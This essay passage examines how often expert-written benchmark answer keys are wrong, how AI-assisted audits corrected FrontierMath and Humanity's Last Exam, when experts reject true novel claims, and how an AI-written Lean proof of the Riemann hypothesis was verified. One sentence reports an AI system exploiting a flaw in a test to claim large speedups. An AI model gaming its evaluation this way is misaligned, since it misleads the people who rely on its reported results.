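The panel also reported Anthropic's statement that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice systems. That is reassuring only to the extent that Claude tried hard to find one, and outsiders can't tell how hard it tried from four finished papers. The panel asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

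## How often expert-written answer keys are wrong

Benchmarks let us measure expert error, which refereeing rarely allows. An expert writes a hard question with a definite answer, other experts review it, and the answer goes into the key. Rechecking the whole key later shows how often the author and the reviewers all missed a mistake.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023, tested for expert error from the start. After a specialist wrote a question, a second specialist tried to answer it and suggested changes, and a third tried the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted it with free use of the web. Writers earned bonuses when the specialists got a question right and the outsiders got it wrong. The outsiders' answers matched the key 34% of the time. The specialists' answers matched it 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding mistakes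 they recognized after reading the writer's explanation. In any of the remaining 26% of cases, either the specialist or the key could have been wrong, so that figure is not an error rate for the key.

### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) announced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, which a program can grade and a model has almost no chance of guessing. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

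Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also sent a random sample of problems for a second review, which found errors in about 1 in 20. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. That estimate included fatal ambiguities in the question as well as faults in the answer or the grading program. By then Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but used 10% as a cautious figure.

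Few outsiders could have found more errors. Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private so that models can't train on them. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, could see many of the solutions, but most mathematicians couldn't. Even the published samples contained a mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch corrected the wording of one in January 2026, after several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. That month Epoch also found that its grading program had been mishandling one of the hardest problems, which five versions of OpenAI's models had in fact solved.

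On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

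Errors were no more common in the hardest problems than in the rest. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems (38%) in Tier 4, the research-level tier, and 128 of the 300 (43%) in the easier tiers. But it removed 7 of the 19 and only 5 of the 128, which suggests that errors in research-level problems are harder to fix.

If most of these errors were there from the beginning, the second reviewers in 2024 caught only about one in eight, since they found errors in 5% of problems when about 42% had them. The medical reviewers in Schroter's experiment caught about 30% of the errors planted in the papers they reviewed. The one-in-eight estimate is rough, because Epoch may have applied a stricter standard in 2026 and the 2024 sample may have been unusually clean.

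The errors also distorted estimates of what AI could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all the runs it had and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in the easier tiers, or 57%, had been solved by at least one model. It guessed that further runs would raise this to 70% at most. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. By the later count, only about 57% of the problems in those tiers were sound. The match with the share already solved could be a coincidence, because a model can solve a flawed problem or fail a sound one. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI may have seemed so only because the answer key was wrong.

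Scores rose for all models on the corrected version, but their rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. A faulty key can therefore still be used to rank models if its errors lower all their scores about equally, even if the scores themselves are badly wrong.

It's less clear how much of the rise came from the corrections. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrected problems. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems, and the new version has 41. If GPT-5.5 had failed every flawed problem before and solved all 12 corrected ones afterwards, its score would have risen from 17 out of 48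 to 29 out of 41, or 71%. So the corrections could explain nearly all of the rise, but only if the model solved every corrected problem. Differences between the two runs probably account for some of it.

### Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath covers one subject, but for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors. They wanted questions that AI couldn't answer, so they tested each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

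This filter also concentrates mistakes. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers in the key, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter throws out 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers one of those correctly appears to have failed. Bad questions therefore rise from 5% of the submissions to 21% of what is left. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, the figure would be 51%. As AI improves, wrong keys will make up a growing share of the questions that pass the filter.

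The human review had to remove these. Reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question got one to three reviews before organizers and expert reviewers made the final selection. But the first round was mainly meant to help contributors write better questions, and the instructions didn't require reviewers to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for biology, reported that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. It used an AI system to search the scientific literature for evidence against the answers, and human experts checked a sample.

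The benchmark's makers arrived at lower figures. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers overall, and a follow-up review of questions in biology, chemistry and health gave about 18%. The same reviews give 25% instead of 18% if an answer counts as disputed when even one reviewer dissents, so the estimate depends partly on the rule for combining opinions.

The largest audit came from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside specialists separately judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts compared the results with the specialists' judgments. Only 668 questions passed without changes. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable,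 AI models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 that nobody could confirm or repair with confidence.

Not all of the 1,143 questions that needed changes, 46% of the total, had faulty answers, because some needed changes only to the explanation, which plays no part in grading. The models' scores give a better estimate of the share that were faulty. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, a gain of 38 points. Its score on all the text-only questions rose by about 10 points. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only questions, and the scores of four other models give almost exactly the same figure. The share of faulty questions could be higher, because the 689 uncertain questions may include more errors.

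The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. Phan and colleagues had reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, which they took as a sign that the models' confidence did not reflect the limits of their knowledge. Zhai and colleagues found that, on the changed questions, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 points to 28 after the corrections, because many of its confident answers had been right.

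The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. These audits don't give a general error rate for experts, because choosing questions that AI models failed also favored questions with wrong answer keys. Experts probably make fewer mistakes on hard questions that weren't chosen this way.

### Wrong answers, bad questions and real disputes

An audit that reports a single error rate counts several kinds of failure together, and only some of them are wrong answers from experts.

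Sometimes the question is clear but the answer in the key is false. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for a formula for the size of a geometric object in *n* dimensions. Zhai and colleagues worked out the answer for small values of *n* and found that the formula in the key gave wrong results. The correct formula is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Anyone who can work out the small cases can confirm the error without relying on opinion.

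In other cases the question itself is faulty. One chemistry question gave inconsistent molecular masses, so no answer could be correct. Its author may have understood the chemistry but miscopied a number. The misworded FrontierMath sample was similar, since the models and the author were answering different questions.

Competent people also disagree about the answers to some questions. FutureHouse's best-known example asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key said oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, which decay in about a millisecond, and chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive. Whether the key is right depends on how one defines "gas", "noble" and "on Earth".

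The results vary by subject. Among the questions that failed the first stage of the Alibaba audit, 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers marked between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. That is partly because the team attempted repairs in only five scientific fields. But it also means that keys are hardest to audit where no calculation can settle the answer, and that a low count of proven errors in such a field is weak evidence of how reliable its experts are.

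Wrong answers to clear questions matter most for judging superhuman work, because they show that a credentialed author and one or more credentialed reviewers can approve a definite but false claim in their own field. Neither benchmark's published totals cleanly separate these errors from the other cases, so 42% and 26% are better read as upper limits on the rate of such errors among the questions the auditors could settle.

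### When a model disagrees with the key

As models improve, a mismatch with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that a model is wrong, even if the key doesn't change. The same is true of a referee's rejection.

Suppose 80 of a key's 1,000 answers, or 8%, are wrong. Suppose also that a model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and that when both are wrong they give different answers. A model that is right half the time gets 40 of the 80 questions with wrong keys right and the other 40 wrong. It also gets 460 of the remaining 920 questions wrong. So it disagrees with the key on 540 questions and is right on 40 of them, or about 7%.

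A model that is right 95% of the time correctly answers 76 of the 80 questions the key gets wrong. On the other 4, the model and the key give different wrong answers. The model also gets 46 questions wrong that the key gets right. It therefore disagrees with the key 126 times and is right in 76 of those cases, or about 60%. The table shows how often the model is right when it disagrees, for this key and for one with 25% of its answers wrong.

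| Model's true accuracy | 8% of key wrong | 25% of key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 20% |
| 80% | 24% | 50% |
| 90% | 42% | 69% |
| 95% | 60% | 83% |
| 99% | 89% | 96% |

For a model that solved 2% of problems, as the models of 2024 did, the figure with the better key would be about one in 600. Nobody could have used such a model to find errors in the key. With today's models, a disagreement with the key is one of the best reasons to recheck a question.

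The faulty key also limits how high an accurate model can score. With 8% of the key wrong, a perfect model would score 92%, and the model that is right 95% of the time would score about 87%. A model that learned to repeat the experts' mistakes could outscore both.

The assumption that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated is doubtful, since a question that misled its author may well mislead a model too. Suppose the model is still right 95% of the time but answers only half of the 80 questions with wrong keys correctly. It makes 40 of its 50 mistakes on those questions and 10 on the others. If it never gives the same wrong answer as the key, it disagrees with the key 90 times. The model is right in 40 of those cases, or 44% instead of 60%, while the key is wrong in 80 of them.

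So when a model disagrees with the answer key, that can be strong evidence that the key is wrong without being good evidence that the model is right. This makes models more useful for finding suspicious answers than for supplying correct ones.

### Correcting keys with the help of models

The FrontierMath review used AI in this way, with models helping to flag problems and people then reviewing them. Its result supports Christiano's claim that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. The mathematicians who first reviewed the problems had missed many errors, and a human review a month after the flags led Epoch to correct or remove 147 problems. This is some evidence that, with AI's help, people can judge work they couldn't audit alone, though answer keys can't show how far that help extends.

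Reviewers can also make mistakes when confirming a flaw, particularly if they have already seen the models' answers. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept the proposals if both were the same model. The key's answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly always, arguing that the question's author had confused a theoretical property with a quirk of the hardware. They are right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test on real chips might well see a few rejections, and the author may have been testing for that knowledge. A reviewer who relies on textbooks, or on models trained on them, can remove from the key the knowledge that made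 the question hard.

Agreement among several models offers only limited protection against this. Epoch AI sorted its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 solved problems had been solved in at least two groups. It concluded that models from different developers have similar strengths, and they may share weaknesses too. Zhai and colleagues told their experts not to treat agreement among models as proof.

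Their procedure was still more likely to catch some errors than others. Consistent failures by strong models gave the experts a reason to recheck a question, but answers that matched the key did not, even where the question's author and the models had made the same mistake. Errors that experts and AI systems share are therefore the most likely to survive this kind of audit.

Rising scores can't show that the corrections were right, either. Scores go up when an auditor replaces a wrong answer with the right one that the models had given, but also when the auditor replaces a right answer with a wrong one that many models gave. Zhai and colleagues report that models became more confident after faulty questions were repaired, and treat this as evidence that the repairs worked. It is decent evidence that the new wording is clearer, but weaker evidence that the new answers are right, since models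 had helped to propose them.

The same problem affects how we read the latest scores. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. A model would be very unlikely to match that many long, unguessable answers if the key still contained many errors. If mathematicians worked out the corrected answers without seeing any model's answers, the agreement is excellent evidence that both the key and the model are right. It is weaker evidence to the extent that they started from a model's answer and checked whether it looked convincing.

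An auditor can reduce this risk by asking an expert to solve a flagged question before seeing the key or the models' answers. Rechecking a random sample of the questions on which everyone agrees would also help, since that is the only way to estimate how many shared mistakes remain. Both checks take a specialist hours or days per problem on a benchmark like FrontierMath, and reviewers with that much time might have caught more of the errors in the first place.

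## When experts reject correct claims that have no precedent

Experts sometimes reject true claims. This is harder to measure than their acceptance of false ones, such as wrong answers in an answer key, because hardly anyone checks the claims a field has rejected. The risk is highest with unprecedented claims, which conflict with or fall outside what a field's experts accept. If AI systems make discoveries that no person would have made, some will be unprecedented in this sense.

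### Drifting continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He noted that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that the two continents share fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles. He also pointed to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot.

Most geologists rejected continental drift, and they had good reasons. Wegener thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, driven by tidal forces and a slight force towards the equator. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Geologists already explained the fossils shared between continents by land bridges that had since sunk. Some of Wegener's evidence was also bad, such as measurements that put Greenland's westward movement at tens of metres a year,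 roughly a thousand times too fast. At a symposium in New York in 1926, the geologist Rollin Chamberlin repeated a colleague's complaint that believing Wegener meant forgetting 70 years of geology and starting again.

Geologists changed their minds about continental drift in the 1960s, more than thirty years after Wegener's death. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned in 1963 that, since the field reverses from time to time, a sea floor spreading outwards from a ridge should have matching magnetic stripes on both sides. Survey ships had found the stripes by 1966.

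The critics were right that continents don't plough through the sea floor, because in the modern theory the sea floor moves too. But they wrongly treated a good argument against Wegener's mechanism as a good reason to reject continental movement.

### Forbidden crystals

In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman, working at the US National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons produced a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same when rotated by a tenth of a turn. Crystallographers took sharp spots as evidence of a crystal, which they defined as a structure that repeats at regular intervals. But no repeating structure can have this symmetry, for much the same reason that regular pentagons can't tile a floor without gaps.

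The standard explanation for such patterns was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow joined at an angle and their combined pattern can have a symmetry that none of them has alone. Shechtman looked for twins and found none. The head of his research group still gave him a textbook to read and later asked him to leave the group. In 1984 the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected a paper by Shechtman and Ilan Blech, but *Physical Review Letters* published a shorter one, with two more authors, that November. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, kept proposing twinned structures until he died in 1994.

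The theorem that the critics relied on is correct, but they wrongly assumed that only repeating structures produce sharp spots. Within weeks of Shechtman's paper, the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of orderly structures that never repeat but still produce sharp spots. Many of the remaining doubters accepted the finding after 1987, when groups in France and Japan grew samples large enough to study with X-rays, which crystallographers trusted more than electron microscopes. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal.

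### Bacteria in the stomach

In 1979, Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. In 1981 he began studying them with a young doctor, Barry Marshall. They examined 100 patients and found the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach.

Doctors at the time blamed ulcers on excess acid, often made worse by stress, and many believed that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Drugs that reduce acid did heal ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back. Sceptics also argued, more convincingly, that many people carry the bacteria and never get an ulcer, and that the bacteria might settle in tissue that is already damaged. A survey of patients can't show whether the infection or the damage came first.

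In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down Marshall's request to present the work at its annual meeting. The next year he drank a culture of the bacteria and within about ten days developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. That was evidence that the bacteria cause gastritis, but he didn't get an ulcer.

Trials of treatment were more convincing. In a 1988 trial by Marshall and colleagues, healed ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who had cleared them. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Researchers spent much of the delay of about ten years collecting the evidence that sceptics had been right to ask for.

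### What happens to rejected papers

These cases are famous because the rejected scientists turned out to be right, so they can't show how often that happens. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) instead followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* or *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62 of them. Other journals eventually published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

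The 14 most cited papers had all been rejected by at least one of the three journals. Editors had rejected 12 of them without sending them to referees.

This result isn't good evidence that the editors were biased against outstanding papers. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. But the result doesn't suggest that they were good at spotting outstanding papers either. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, said that editors choose papers for their relevance to readers, and that an excellent biotechnology study might not suit a clinical journal.

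Referees do better on most papers. In Siler and colleagues' study, the papers referees liked more later got more citations. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a similar result from economics, where David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that even among rejected papers, those with better reviews were later cited more. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected papers got only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Most rejected papers are therefore probably weaker than accepted ones, but these results don't show how experts treat the most unusual work.

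### Do experts penalize novelty?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this by taking over part of a grant competition at an American medical school. They had 142 accomplished researchers each score 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, on a scale of 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. A librarian assigned each proposal standard medical keywords, and the team measured novelty by counting how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in the published literature.

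Small amounts of novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored poorly. In a linear estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for differences such as the author's publication record.

Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own specialty about one point lower, perhaps because they saw more of the faults. The people best qualified to judge an unusual idea may also be the harshest. But nobody knows how the proposals would have turned out, and Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average.

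In a later study, *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined 661,643 research papers from 2001. The papers were already 15 years old, so the researchers could look at their long-term outcomes. They called a paper novel if its references included a pair of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. They then compared the most novel 1% of papers in each field with papers that had no new pairs.

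After 15 years, the highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in the field, but they were also more likely to be among the least cited tenth. For the first two years, they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited. Their later advantage came from other fields, where their odds of being top cited were 95% higher. They had no significant advantage in their own field.

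This fits the idea that a field's own experts are slow to see the value of unusual work, although unusual work may also take longer to build on. Wang and colleagues probably overstate the rewards of novelty, because they counted a new combination only if somebody used it again within three years. Their data also leave out papers that no journal would publish.

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth is accepted only when its opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, publications in the field by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21%, while those by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately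 likely to be highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. The paper also notes that earlier researchers found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The result suggests that experts can keep a claim out of a field without rejecting it, but it isn't evidence that eminent experts judge badly.

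### Why rejecting most of these claims makes sense

Most unprecedented claims are wrong. In September 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from Switzerland had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists assumed there was a mistake, and within months the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Geologists were wrong to reject Wegener's theory of continental drift, but they also rejected many other people's ideas that nobody has had reason to revisit.

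As in ordinary refereeing, a rejected claim is more likely to be right when its source is right more often. Suppose an expert accepts 60% of right claims and 2% of wrong ones. If 100 of a source's 10,000 claims are right, the expert rejects 40 right claims and 9,702 wrong ones, so 0.4% of the rejected claims are right. If 5,000 are right, the expert rejects 2,000 right claims and 4,900 wrong ones, so 29% of the rejected claims are right.

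| Share of all claims that are right | Share of accepted claims that are right | Share of rejected claims that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 77% | 4% |
| 50% | 97% | 29% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 79% |

This expert's "no" is weak evidence. In every row of the table, it lowers the odds that a claim is right by a factor of about 2.5, while a "yes" raises them by a factor of 30. Nearly all the rejected claims in the first row are wrong, mainly because nearly all the claims in that row were wrong to begin with. An expert who has spent a career judging claims like these could easily mistake that record for good judgment.

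When only 1% of claims are right, the strict expert is still the better judge. The strict expert makes about 24 mistakes per 1,000 claims, while a more lenient one, who accepts 90% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones, makes 100. If half the claims are right, the lenient expert still makes 100 mistakes, but the strict one makes 210. Experts who learned their habits on human claims would therefore need to be less strict with an AI system that is usually right, unless accepting a wrong claim does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

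An AI system could answer 95% of ordinary questions correctly and still be wrong about most of its surprising claims, so the accuracy rate that matters here is the one for unprecedented claims.

### How experts have treated surprising AI results

The best-known example of experts doubting a machine is the 37th move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, though a single win is weak evidence that any one move was good.

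The mathematics of 2025 and 2026 has produced no equally clear example, though several AI results went against what experts believed. One of these results concerns the six-dimensional sphere. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a "complex structure", roughly a consistent way of labelling their points with complex numbers. By 1951 mathematicians had an answer for every dimension except six.

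Experts had learned to distrust anyone who claimed to have settled whether the 6-sphere has a complex structure. Atiyah (2016), in *The Non-Existent Complex 6-Sphere*, wrote that people had proposed many solutions in both directions over more than 60 years and that "mistakes have always been found". He then offered his own short proof that the structure doesn't exist. Most mathematicians also leaned toward that view. Etesi (2005), in *The six-sphere is a complex manifold*, argued that the structure does exist, and suggested that the general disbelief came partly from aesthetic distaste, since the most natural candidate was known to fail.

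On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet that the structure exists and posted a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude. According to Kakaes in *Transformation*, the result contradicted an influential 1996 paper. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, called Alpöge's paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check".

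All this would once have led most experts to ignore the result. But within about three weeks, Philip Engel had redone the calculations and convinced himself it was true, and Boris Alexeev at OpenAI had formally proved a version of it. Mathematicians now think the 1996 paper is wrong. Etesi's conclusion was right, although that doesn't make his argument for it sound.

Some signs that experts use to dismiss a claim without reading it closely are now misleading. In 2008 Scott Aaronson listed ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Two of them are that it conflicts with a known impossibility result, as the six-sphere paper appeared to, and that its techniques seem "too wimpy for the problem at hand". In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. According to Quanta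 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one combined old ones.

Aaronson's signs were useful because people who try to solve a famous problem with familiar tools nearly always make a mistake. But an AI system able to use the tools of every field can find combinations that people overlooked.

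The companies also made their claims easier to believe. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best way to arrange points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company privately asked outside mathematicians to verify the proof. Nine of them wrote a companion paper, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Thomas Bloom was among those who vouched for the result, although he had dismissed OpenAI's claims about ten other Erdős problems seven months earlier. He judged each claim on its merits, which is more useful than trusting or distrusting everything from one company.

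In July, Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. Finding it was very hard, but The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* points out that any mathematician can check it by hand. Expert scepticism hardly matters for a claim like this, because sceptics can easily check it themselves.

By November expectations had changed a lot. When Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it existed only as computer code, with no readable version. Even so, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that day that the experts starting to check the code did not expect to hit obstacles. They were already treating Alpöge and Claude as a source that is usually right.

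Experts can also accept claims that are wrong. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system made some programs for AI chips run 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that one of these programs was slower than the original, and the company admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the test. OpenAI at first believed its own wrong answer to a First Proof problem. Some of the hundreds of papers it released in October 2026 needed correcting or withdrawing, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

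A good record in mathematics doesn't carry over to other subjects either. In *Various and Sundry*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit describes a physics paper, largely written by AI, that drew conclusions from the Jacobian counterexample and appeared less than 15 hours after it. He calls the paper "completely worthless", but says it isn't obviously different from many others in the same area of theoretical physics. An expert who trusted it because AI had just been right about the Jacobian conjecture would have relied on the wrong track record. AI companies choose which mathematical results to announce and usually check them first, while anyone can submit an AI-written physics paper.

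The lack of documented cases of experts wrongly dismissing an AI result is reassuring mainly in mathematics, where someone can usually check the proof. In most sciences, a correct idea that experts reject may never get the experiment that would have shown it was right.

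## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave to people

Proof checkers can show when an expert has wrongly doubted or accepted a theorem. In 2026 AI systems began writing very long proofs in a form that these programs can test. People no longer have to check the steps of such a proof, but they still have to check that it proves the intended theorem.

### How a program checks a proof

Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, is a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, but an author can write "sorry" in place of the proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does with the theorem that 2 = 2.

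A slightly harder theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its formal version uses the definition that a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The proof starts with two even numbers, *r* + *r* and *s* + *s*, and has to supply a number that gives their total when added to itself. That number is *r* + *s*, and the proof uses library theorems about reordering sums to turn (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) into (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*).

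To check a proof about even numbers, a program confirms that the library contains each cited theorem, that the theorem's conditions hold, and that each step produces exactly the symbols the next step needs. These checks don't depend on why even numbers matter, and the same is true of a much longer proof about primes.

Every proof has to pass Lean's kernel, a small program that checks the steps. The rest of Lean helps authors write proofs and fills in routine details, and if it makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. Most authors also build on Mathlib, a shared library whose contents human experts review. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

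Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that few people could write them. After the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture ran out of energy, he led a project to write it out formally. This took about 20 years of work in total and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Lines are a poor measure of work, because AI systems write bloated code. For example, people cut an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even so, formal proofs have clearly become much easier to produce.

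Machine-checked proofs are still much longer than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 18-page solution to Erdős's unit distance problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean. The original solution could cite a deep theorem, but Lean's library, Mathlib, didn't contain that theorem, so the formal version had to prove it from the beginning.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

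On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out, there was no paper to referee. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

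1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The first question was the easiest, because Mathlib already contained the statement. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how evenly the primes are spread. In Mathlib's version, if the function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

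Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition beforehand. Without their work, nobody could have certified the proof so quickly, since an error in that one sentence could have made the other 17 million lines worthless. The earlier vetting also meant that Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit their proof.

Compiling the code turns what the author wrote into a fully spelled-out proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without an error on the day of the announcement. By the next day dozens of people had compiled them and got identical output. The memory required can be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment until the company lent him a machine with 500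 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because code can compile and still prove something other than the intended statement. An author could give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to an easier statement, or change a definition it depends on. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly the statement in that file. Sutherland also checked that the copy of Mathlib used with the proof was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

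To answer the fourth question, people first looked at the proof's axioms, the statements it takes for granted. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could assume the statement that needs proving, and Lean also lists any leftover "sorry" as an extra axiom. Rute (2025), advising amateurs in an online discussion among Lean users, warned that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

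Several programs then checked the steps. Lean's own kernel accepted every file, as did lean4lean after Sutherland raised a time limit for five files. Nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Con-leche, a newer checker, took just over three minutes. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code might interfere with a check. Nanoda and con-leche therefore worked from an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that contains no executable code.

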